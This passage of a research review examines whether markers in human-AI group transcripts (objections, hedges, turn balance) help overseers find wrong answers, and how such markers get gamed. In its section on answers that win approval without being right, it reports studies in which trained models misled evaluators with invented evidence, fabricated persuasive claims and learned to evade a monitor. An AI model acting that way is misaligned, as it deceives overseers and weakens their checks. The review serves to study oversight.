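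| Features | Beat the members' mean: whole / 20 s | Beat the best member: whole / 20 s | Did worse than the worst member: whole / 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.55 / 0.54 |
| Wording | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Ideas, balance and matching | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Parts of speech | 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
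| All combined | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.57 |

The best AUC, 0.60, is better than chance but weak. Parts of speech alone reached 0.59, so the other features added almost nothing. Even if the four feature sets had been completely unrelated, we would expect a combined AUC of only about 0.61, so overlap between them is not the main reason the result is weak.

The researchers tested the models on puzzles not used in training, so the models could not succeed by learning which place names belonged to easy puzzles. But the average player took part in about four games, and the researchers don't describe keeping all of a player's games in either the training set or the test set. The models may have learned something about particular people. The models also used information that an ordinary transcript would lack, including how players moved the map marker and how confident they were before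 the discussion.

All three outcomes measure gain rather than correctness, so even with a perfect model, an overseer could not have identified which guesses were close to the true location. The game has since produced far more data, with nearly 12,600 team games completed by the time of the study by Fu and colleagues. That is enough for a stricter test on new players.

### Recorded meetings and Navy exercises

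Other researchers have tried to predict group performance from recordings of spoken discussions. Murray and Oertel (2018), in *Predicting Group Performance in Task-Based Interaction*, used winter survival exercises like the one Yan and colleagues gave their groups. Kubasova, Murray and Braley, in *Analyzing Verbal and Nonverbal Features for Predicting Group Performance*, recorded 28 more groups, roughly doubling the number. Georgila, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Can Dialogue Features Help Predict Team Performance?*, studied US Navy officers who worked in teams of six to defend a simulated ship against aircraft. The table compares the two later studies with StreetCrowd.

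| Study | Groups | Outcome | Tested on | Simple comparison | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niculae and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil | 1,450 games | Whether the team beat its members' mean | Unseen puzzles | AUC of 0.52 from basic facts | AUC of 0.60 |
| Kubasova and colleagues | 57 | Distance from an expert ranking | Unseen groups | Squared error of 5.30 from guessing the average | 4.25 from sound, 5.88 from text |
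| Georgila and colleagues | 16 | Experts' ratings of teamwork, from 1 to 5 | Each team in turn, after training on the other 15 | Typical errors of 0.71 to 1.35 points from always guessing 3 | 0.45 to 0.92 points |

The survival exercise comes closest to what an overseer needs, because it scores a group's answer against an expert's. Kubasova and colleagues measured 102 features of the words and 76 features of the sound, such as variation in pitch and loudness. None of their models that used the words, with or without the sound, predicted scores better than guessing the average. Their best model used sound alone and reduced the squared error by about 20%, but this improvement was only marginally significant.

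They also report that this model accounted for 86% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.86). That figure is inconsistent with the 20% reduction in error on new groups. It probably measures how well the model fitted the groups it was trained on, and an overseer would have to rely on the 20% figure.

The most important single feature was the number of filled pauses, such as "uh" and "hmm". Groups with more of them came closer to the expert ranking. Kubasova and colleagues suggest that unsure members deliberate more carefully. But the model that ranked this feature highest predicted worse than guessing the average, so the feature needs testing in new groups. Filled pauses would also be missing from most chat logs and from any transcript edited to remove them.

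Murray and Oertel had more success with text. Their best models combined words and sound, and words alone also did well. Their text model also failed at first, as Kubasova and colleagues point out. It improved after Murray and Oertel quadrupled the training data with data augmentation, which makes extra examples from existing ones, and used domain adaptation, which borrows data from a related task. These techniques can help a model learn from a small dataset, but they don't provide new groups to test it on.

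The Navy results look better than they are, because always guessing 3 is a weak comparison. The average clarity rating was 3.94, so always guessing 3 gave a typical error of 1.35 points. Guessing the average of the other teams would have reduced the error to about 1.04, and the best model reduced it to 0.80. For the use of standard terms, the corresponding errors are 0.83, about 0.50 and 0.45, so the model barely improved on guessing the average.

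Georgila and colleagues also tried six versions of the main model for each rating, and the table shows the best of the six. For error correction, the typical error was 0.47 points for one version and 0.80 to 0.90 for the other five. With only 16 teams, one good result out of six could easily be luck. All the teams worked through the same scenario, so we don't know whether the models would work on another.

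The ratings measured how well the officers communicated, not whether they identified the right aircraft. Some ratings almost repeat the features used to predict them. For example, experts rated a team's brevity, and the model's inputs included average words per turn.

### Language models as readers

The Navy study suggests that an overseer could automate much of the coding. Georgila and colleagues trained GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each message as a request, a command, a confirmation and so on. Predictions based on its labels were about as good as those based on human labels.

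Human coders also had the harder task of marking whether someone had resolved each request, suggestion or command, which an overseer might well want to know. They agreed less about how a request ended than about how it began (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 compared with 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). Eight coded dialogues are too few to show whether this extra coding improves predictions.

Language models can also read a whole conversation at once, but they make mistakes. In *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* (2026), a model analyzed the chats of groups choosing a restaurant. Its F1 score was 0.67 for identifying suggestions but only 0.41 for identifying how others responded to them. It also rated people as more cooperative than they were, partly because it classified their responses as too positive. An overseer who used such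 a model to look for disagreement would miss some important objections.

Most other work predicts something different from correctness. The review *Automatic Analysis of Collaboration Through Human Conversational Data Resources* (2026) describes models that predict collaboration quality, individual effort and group cohesion. *TeamLLM* (2026) reports 96% accuracy at predicting conversation from sensor data on 16 groups, but this doesn't help an overseer who already knows that the group talked.

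No published study appears to have tested how well a current language model can tell right from wrong answers by reading whole transcripts of human-AI groups. Such a test would need a control in which the model is given only the question and the group's answer, because a capable model might solve the problem itself. On the Wason card task, for example, a model that can already solve the puzzle can reject the answer "A and 4" without using the discussion. Only better accuracy with the transcript than without it would show that the discussion contained useful evidence.

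An overseer doesn't need to care where the improvement comes from. If a model can judge the answer directly, that is a good reason to use it. But a model that makes the same mistakes as the group's AI would also tend to approve them.

### Whether the talk adds anything

Group members differ in skill, first answers and confidence before anyone speaks. If these factors already determine the group's answer, an overseer may learn nothing new from the discussion. *Communication and Group Decision making Processes* (2021) notes that researchers widely regard a group's process as one of the most important influences on its decisions. The communication researcher Dean Hewes has challenged this assumption since 1986 with what he calls the socio-egocentric model.

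Three people can each think about a problem and then take turns voicing their own thoughts, saying "good point" to each other before continuing with whatever they were going to say. The transcript looks like a discussion even though each of them would have given the same answer without talking. Hewes argued that researchers must rule out this possibility before they credit the talk with any effect on the outcome.

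Transcript markers could still predict correct answers if Hewes were right. Knowledgeable people may give more reasons, so groups that give more reasons would be right more often even if the reasons persuaded nobody. But in that case an overseer could learn as much by testing the members beforehand, and getting a group to give more reasons would not improve its answer.

*The existential center of small groups* (2011) replies that group members interact at length and sometimes contentiously, which shows that their interaction accomplishes something beyond what their individual thinking does. This is a weak argument that interaction makes judgments more correct, since people also hold long meetings to be polite, to share responsibility or because their manager called one.

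Studies of what people say in groups give Hewes some support. *Examining functional communication as egocentric or group-centric* reanalysed four published sets of group discussions. Individually, the sets contained a large proportion of egocentric speech and very few group-level connections. When the researchers recoded and combined them, both egocentric and group-centric speech appeared. *An application of the socioegocentric model to information-sharing discussions* (2011) studied groups choosing the best of several candidates. The facts people mentioned were related by whether they were favourable or unfavourable, but only at the individual level. Information sharing showed no group-level effects, although other features of the discussions did.

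However, experiments rule out the strongest version of the claim, that talk never matters. In Bahrami and colleagues' visual task, for example, pairs beat their stronger member only when they could talk. Some DeliData groups also found the right answer although no member had started with it, and Karadzhov and colleagues conclude that more happened than the best initial answer spreading through the group. This evidence is less direct, because some members might have reached the right answer by thinking for longer on their own.

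*Group discussion as interactive dialogue or as serial monologue* (2000) found that members of five-person groups were influenced most by the people they interacted with, while members of ten-person groups were influenced most by the dominant speaker. A transcript dominated by one speaker may therefore deserve more attention when the group is large. If three members of a group of five start out wrong and the dominant speaker is no more likely than anyone else to be right, the speaker has a 60% chance of being wrong. An overseer needs the members' first answers as well as the turn counts to see this risk.

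Hewes also worked on models in which communication does change what members believe, as BINUS University's *What You Need to Know About : Dual-level connectionist models of group cognition* explains. It is still unclear how much an overseer can learn from a transcript beyond what the members could have reported before they met.

The transcript may add less than it seems to, because first preferences also shape the discussion. In *Charles Pavitt on Social Influence During Group Decision Making*, Pavitt (2014) reports that the student groups he watched, at least 100 of them, exchanged preferences first and exchanged relevant information only if they disagreed. Groups that generally agreed on one option never said anything good about another. An overseer may therefore learn mostly from a one-sided transcript that the members agreed from the start, which a vote before the discussion would have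 shown with less effort.

Two StreetCrowd results also support collecting facts from before the discussion. Productive teams had been more confident on average before they started talking (p < 0.00001), and the first 20 seconds of conversation predicted productive games almost as well as the whole conversation did. Early messages may set the course of a discussion, but they may also reflect who is on the team. Facts from before the discussion aren't a strong predictor either, since Sheffer and colleagues' PCS had only modest results.

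A direct test would compare two models, one trained on members' track records, first answers and confidence, and the other on the same facts plus the transcript markers. The difference between their AUCs on unseen groups would show how much the markers improve prediction. None of the prediction studies here reports this comparison with the correctness of the group's answer as the outcome.

### Choosing which 200 answers to check

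Even a weak signal can be useful to an overseer who can't check everything. Suppose human-AI groups have produced 1,000 judgments, 300 of them wrong, and the overseer can check only 200. Checking 200 at random would find about 60 errors.

Now suppose that a program gives every transcript a suspicion score, and the overseer checks the 200 with the highest scores. To work out how many errors this would find, we have to assume something about the scores. Let them follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) among right answers, and another with the same variance but a higher mean among wrong answers. The distance between the means, in standard deviations, is

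d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. This gives d = 0.36 for an AUC of 0.60 and d = 1.19 for an AUC of 0.80. The overseer's cut-off t is the score that exactly 200 transcripts exceed:

300 × [1 − Φ(t − d)] + 700 × [1 − Φ(t)] = 200

The first term is the number of errors the overseer finds, and the second is the number of right answers the overseer checks unnecessarily. For an AUC of 0.60, the cut-off is about 0.96. The table also shows how many answers the overseer would have to check to find 240 of the 300 errors.

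| Method | Errors found in 200 checks | Errors missed | Error rate among the 800 unchecked | Checks needed to find 240 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 240 | 30% | 800 |
| AUC of 0.60 | 82 | 218 | 27% | 720 |
| AUC of 0.80 | 135 | 165 | 21% | 495 |

Checking guided by the weaker signal finds about a third more errors than the same number of random checks, but it still misses 218 of the 300. An overseer who must catch most errors gains much less from it, since finding 240 would still take 720 checks.

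The signal is worth using only if scoring the transcripts takes less time than the checks it saves. The overseer would need about 274 random checks to find 82 errors, so the weaker signal saves 74. If a check takes an hour, scoring the 1,000 transcripts is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 4.4 minutes each. The stronger signal saves about 249 checks, which would justify up to 15 minutes per transcript. A program that counts turns is easily fast enough, but two people coding every speech for justification and respect probably would not be.

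The number of errors found also depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose a marker appears in 20% of wrong answers and never in right ones, which gives it an AUC of 0.60. The overseer would check the 60 answers with the marker first, spend the other 140 checks at random and find about 96 errors in total. A marker that appears in 20% of right answers and never in wrong ones also has an AUC of 0.60, but it only lets the overseer skip 140 answers, and 200 random checks among the rest would find about 70 errors. An overseer should therefore measure how many errors a signal helps find within the available budget, not just its AUC.

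These figures assume that every check gives the right verdict and that members aren't producing the markers on purpose. They also treat all errors as equally harmful. If one wrong answer would cost $100,000 and another $1,000, the first deserves a check even if its transcript looks much less suspicious.

The StreetCrowd AUC of 0.60 measures how well a model predicts a team's improvement over its own members, so it is only a stand-in for how well a model would predict wrong answers. The AUC for wrong answers could be higher or lower. Models that used the survival groups' words did no better than guessing the average.

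### Answers that the signal does not flag

The greatest danger is that an overseer will treat an unflagged answer as safe. In the example with an AUC of 0.60, 27% of the unflagged answers are wrong, only slightly less than the 30% of all answers that were wrong before checking. If the overseer used to read every answer with some suspicion and now accepts the 800 unflagged ones without checking them, the signal could do more harm than good.

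An overseer who trusted consensus and checked only groups that ended in disagreement would have passed all 13 of the human Wason groups in Shao's sample that agreed on a wrong answer.

Checking only flagged answers also prevents the overseer from finding out how well the signal works. If 82 of the 200 flagged answers turn out to be wrong, the overseer still doesn't know how many of the other 800 are wrong. The overseer can fix this by using some of the checks on unflagged answers picked at random.

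With the weaker signal, the overseer could check the 160 most suspicious answers and 40 others at random. This would find about 78 errors instead of 82, but the overseer could use the random checks to estimate the error rate among the unflagged answers. With so few checks, the estimate could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction, but it would become more precise as the overseer added results from later batches. It would also show whether the signal had stopped working, for example after a new AI model had joined the groups.

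## What happens when the markers are rewarded

Random checks can show that a signal has stopped working. One likely reason is that group members have learned which features of a transcript earn approval and now produce them to get it. This gaming is an example of Goodhart's law: once people aim at a measure, it becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to measure. If a company pays bonuses to teams whose transcripts contain objections, its teams will object more, but not necessarily to the right things.

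### Why a marker has to be costly

A marker stays informative under reward only if it is harder to produce without good reasoning than with it. Economists call such a feature a costly signal, following Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. Suppose a group is willing to work up to ten minutes for a good score. A group that understands the problem can write a relevant objection in five minutes, while a group that doesn't would need twenty. Only groups that understand the problem have a reason to write one, so an overseer can identify them by the objection. If an AI can write a plausible objection for any group in three seconds, every group will include one and the overseer will learn nothing from it.

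Job applications have already gone through this change. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off tasks. Before language models became common, workers who tailored their applications to the job had put in more effort and were more likely to complete the work. Making an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Once language models were widespread, tailoring no longer predicted whether hired workers would complete the job. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

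People who don't use AI can be harmed too. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that after an AI writing tool arrived, employers gave less weight to tailored cover letters from all applicants, including those who hadn't used it. An overseer might likewise start to ignore a person's careful objection because AIs produce similar ones all the time.

### How display weakens a marker

A small model shows how much damage gaming can do. Suppose the number of objections in a transcript has a correlation of 0.30 with a correct answer. Groups then add display, meaning extra objections made only for the score. The display is unrelated to correctness and to the objections they would have raised anyway, and its variance across groups is three times the marker's original variance. The covariance with correctness stays the same, but the total variance is now four times as large, so the standard deviation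 doubles and the correlation halves:

new correlation = r / √(1 + k) = 0.30 / √(1 + 3) = 0.15

Here r is the original correlation and k is the variance of the display divided by the marker's original variance. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.30 meant success rates of 65% with the marker and 35% without it. At 0.15, the rates are 57.5% and 42.5%. In the triage example, where 30% of answers were wrong, the same drop in correlation would lower the AUC from about 0.69 to 0.59.

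How far the correlation falls depends on how much the number of objections added for show varies between groups, not on the average number added. If every group added ten, the correlation would still be 0.30, and an overseer who compared groups with each other would judge them as accurately as before. But an overseer who passed any transcript with at least five objections would pass them all.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses a more general version of this problem. In its model, people differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can game the measure. As the stakes rise, their behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about what they would naturally do. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing the behaviour to more observers can make it less informative for the existing ones. An auditor's markers could therefore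 become less informative if the personnel department starts reading the same transcripts.

Unrelated display can push a correlation towards zero but can't make it negative. For that, weaker groups must display more than stronger ones, which is plausible because a group with a poor answer has more need of an impressive transcript. If g is the correlation between display and correctness,

new correlation = (r + g√k) / √(1 + k)

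With the same r and k, the correlation reaches zero when g is −0.17 and falls to −0.11 when g is −0.30. An overseer who still trusted transcripts with many objections would then do worse than one who chose transcripts at random.

Scientific writing shows such a reversal. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used a program to estimate which preprints were written with a language model's help. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of such help, but with a lower chance among papers that showed them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. The program makes mistakes, and researchers chose whether to use a model, so the reversal may partly reflect who used one, though a marker can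 also reverse because weaker authors use it more.

Higher stakes don't always make a measure worse. *Stakes and Signals* compared similar Brazilian students who took the same test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the entrance exam, probably because richer students had prepared for it, but its scores predicted college results better. Preparing for a test may teach students things they need later. Rewarding a marker could have a similar benefit if the easiest way to produce it were to think harder about the problem.

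### The same objection from a believer and from an actor

Objections are a marker that can appear in a transcript without real disagreement behind them. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) had people discuss a management problem by computer in groups of four. One member of each group was secretly working with the experimenters and typed objections from a script. In one condition, she appeared to be a real dissenter. In the other three, the group knew she had been asked to argue against the majority as a devil's advocate. These three conditions differed in whether the group believed she agreed with her lines, believed she disagreed with them, or didn't know.

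In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth reports that the objections were identical in every condition, but only the real dissenter led people to think of more solutions, and more creative ones, afterwards. A devil's advocate had no such effect, even when the group knew she believed her own arguments. In an earlier experiment about compensation for an injury, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view, while those who faced a real dissenter considered both sides.

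An overseer who counted objections would have given all these discussions the same score. However, Nemeth's team measured ideas and thoughts, not correct answers. In a later experiment by Roberto (2012), groups with an assigned devil's advocate did much better on a hidden-profile mystery than groups without one. The two results are compatible, because Roberto didn't compare the advocates with real dissenters. His advocates could also ask their own questions, which may have brought out private information, but his team didn't observe them. Staged objections may therefore help a group, but if every group has an assigned objector, the presence of objections won't show which groups reasoned well.

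When an AI objects because it was instructed to, its teammates may not know that it is playing a role. In their study of 786 people, Yan and colleagues prompted undisclosed AI teammates to be supportive or contrarian, and also to use casual language, express uncertainty and occasionally correct themselves. Participants identified 32% of the AIs as AI, but also mistook 28% of the people for AI. They did notice the stances, rating the contrarian AIs 4.25 out of 7 for conflict and the supportive ones 2.51.

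A program that analysed the wording and timing of the messages did far better than the participants at telling AIs from people, with an AUC of 0.983. The transcripts therefore contained clues that the participants missed. But the program was trained and tested on AIs with the same kind of instructions. Knowing that an objection came from an AI also doesn't show whether the objection is right, and the study didn't test whether any marker predicted correct answers.

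### Answers that win approval without being right

Developers often train language models on human feedback. People rate a model's replies, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training made answers more accurate or only more convincing. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program.

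| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed on any task. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

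In their ICLR Blogposts post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of this effect came from flaws in the experiment. They report that the training software cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions, and that the reward model didn't see the passages at all. When they supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human evaluations.

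The criticism weakens the case that ordinary training misleads people but makes the experiment more relevant to transcript markers. A reward model given an argument without the passage can reward only features that make the argument look good, not correctness. An overseer who rewards markers without checking answers is in the same position. Group members usually have more information than Wen's model was given, so they could still aim for the right answer, but the marker score would give them no extra reason to do so.

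*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports similar side effects in later experiments. In them, training on human feedback raised the share of replies given the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in Britain. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Conversations in the most persuasive conditions contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate,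 across all conditions. This works out to roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccurate claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a small language model play the prosecutor in historical London trials and rewarded it according to how far it moved an AI juror towards conviction. The model was meant to use only a fixed list of evidence, but with an initially sceptical juror, the number of claims it invented rose from about one per trial to more than six. Legitimate strategies such as logical argument also went with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the model was rewarded for persuading the juror whether it used those strategies or invented claims.

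Penalising the prosecutor for 11 manipulative or deceptive strategies cut its use of them by more than half, but also made it less persuasive. Deceptive strategies were harder to remove than coercive ones. The same AI model assigned the penalties and counted the remaining strategies, so the prosecutor may partly have learned to avoid what that model would detect. Training the prosecutor to recognise invented claims made it nearly perfect at recognising them but hardly changed its behaviour.

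### From the easiest marker to the hardest

These results suggest a ranking of the six markers from easiest to hardest to fake. The ranking is inferred, since no experiment has rewarded all six and compared the outcomes.

**Turn balance** comes first because a program can produce it without reading the discussion. The software in Yan's study stopped AIs from sending more than three messages in a row, and a human chair can call on each member in turn.

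**Politeness** takes slightly more effort, since somebody has to word the messages, but it doesn't require understanding the question. Instructions alone changed the AIs' tone in Yan's persona experiment, and *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) reports median positive-tone scores of 90 with supportive instructions and 39 with contrarian ones.

**Hedges** are almost as easy to fake, because a prompt can ask for "maybe" and "I think". Expressing doubt in the right places is harder, because it requires some idea of which answers are likely to be wrong. A member who expresses doubt about ten answers and is wrong about six of them has given the overseer useful information, but the overseer can measure how well doubt matches error only on answers that someone has checked.

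A staged objection takes more work than a hedge because it has to mention something in the discussion, but it doesn't have to be right. "Have we considered the costs?" fits almost any proposal. An objection that identifies a real flaw is much harder to produce, and an overseer who can't judge the flaw will have trouble telling the two kinds of objection apart.

**Admitted errors** require a mistake and a correction consistent with it. People may lose standing by admitting they were wrong, which discourages them from doing it for show. An AI has no such deterrent and could make a trivial mistake just to correct it two messages later. This placing is the least certain of the six, because an AI may find it easier to invent a mistake than to raise a relevant objection.

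**New facts that can be checked** come last because their truth doesn't depend on how a member presents them. If someone writes that a supplier missed its March deadline, the overseer can look at the delivery record. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher give some support for placing them last in *The verifiability approach*. They asked 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not to write statements, and told half of them beforehand that investigators would look for checkable details. The warning made it easier to tell liars from truth-tellers, presumably because truth-tellers could add such details and liars could not. But if nobody checks the facts, a member can invent a delivery date as easily as write a polite sentence.

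### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to audit randomly chosen answers against the truth and reward members only for those results, so that displaying the markers earns them nothing. If a company audits 5% of answers and pays $200 for each audited answer that is right, a correct answer earns $10 on average, the same as if the company checked every answer and paid $10 for each correct one. But the company needs a way to establish the truth. It has none for value questions, and for forecasts it has to wait for the outcome. Quick audits can also fail, as when Wen's evaluators accepted up to 70% of wrong answers.

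Audits also detect gaming slowly. Even an overseer who knew that a marker's original correlation was exactly 0.30 would need about 315 audited answers for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.15. At 40 random audits per batch, that takes about eight batches.

Another defence is to score checkable content instead of style. Software can do some of this scoring. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But the software can't look up what a colleague said on the phone, and a list of true facts can still be irrelevant or one-sided. Asking the AI that supplied a claim whether it is true isn't safe either, because Wei's models became worse at recognising invented claims as persuasion training continued.

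A better score may even encourage more gaming. In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers show in a theoretical model that partly cleaning up a measure can backfire when payments depend on the score, because people who trust the measure more also pay more for each point. The problem doesn't arise when the score only ranks candidates for a fixed number of places. By analogy, using markers to choose the 200 most suspicious transcripts is safer than paying a bonus for every point.

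Overseers could also keep the scoring rule uncertain. In another theoretical model, presented in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that people spread their effort more evenly over two tasks when they don't know exactly how each will affect their pay. A team that doesn't know whether this month's score will depend on objections or on sources has reason to attend to both. Secrecy protects less well against an AI that learns from thousands of scored transcripts, because the AI could infer the average rule from the scores.

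Collecting every member's answer before the discussion makes some markers harder to fake. For example, a member can't pretend to have been persuaded if their first and last recorded answers match. But if the overseer rewards different starting answers, members can agree beforehand to submit different ones, and a developer can instruct one AI to choose an unpopular option. First answers are least likely to be manipulated when members gain nothing from disagreeing, or when their pay depends on whether those answers are right.

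For AI members, the simplest rule is never to train on the marker score. Models can learn to avoid what a monitor detects, which makes the monitor less useful. But this rule isn't enough, because developers can also optimise by selection. In one of Hackenburg's experiments, a program generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Among the open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, without further training of the model that wrote the replies. A company that tries 12 prompts and keeps the one whose transcripts score best is also optimising for the markers.

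### Where nobody aims at the markers

Markers can still be useful for groups that have no reason to produce them. An auditor reading last year's transcripts can use markers that nobody was thinking about at the time. A manager can use them to decide which answers to check, as long as being checked doesn't hurt the team. If every flagged team has to wait a week for approval, teams will soon learn what to put in their transcripts to avoid the delay.

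Some markers can also stay predictive when people are rewarded for showing them. Freelancers always had a reason to tailor their applications, yet tailoring still predicted success as long as it took effort. Complex writing was still a favourable sign in papers without evidence of AI help, even though researchers wanted to impress reviewers.

It is harder to be sure that nobody has optimised an AI's side of the transcript. Even developers who have never heard of turn balance or the discourse quality index reward whatever raters like if they train the AI on human ratings. That may well include politeness, confident explanations and plenty of facts. An overseer therefore has more reason to trust these markers when they come from people who wrote their own messages and had nothing to gain from the score.
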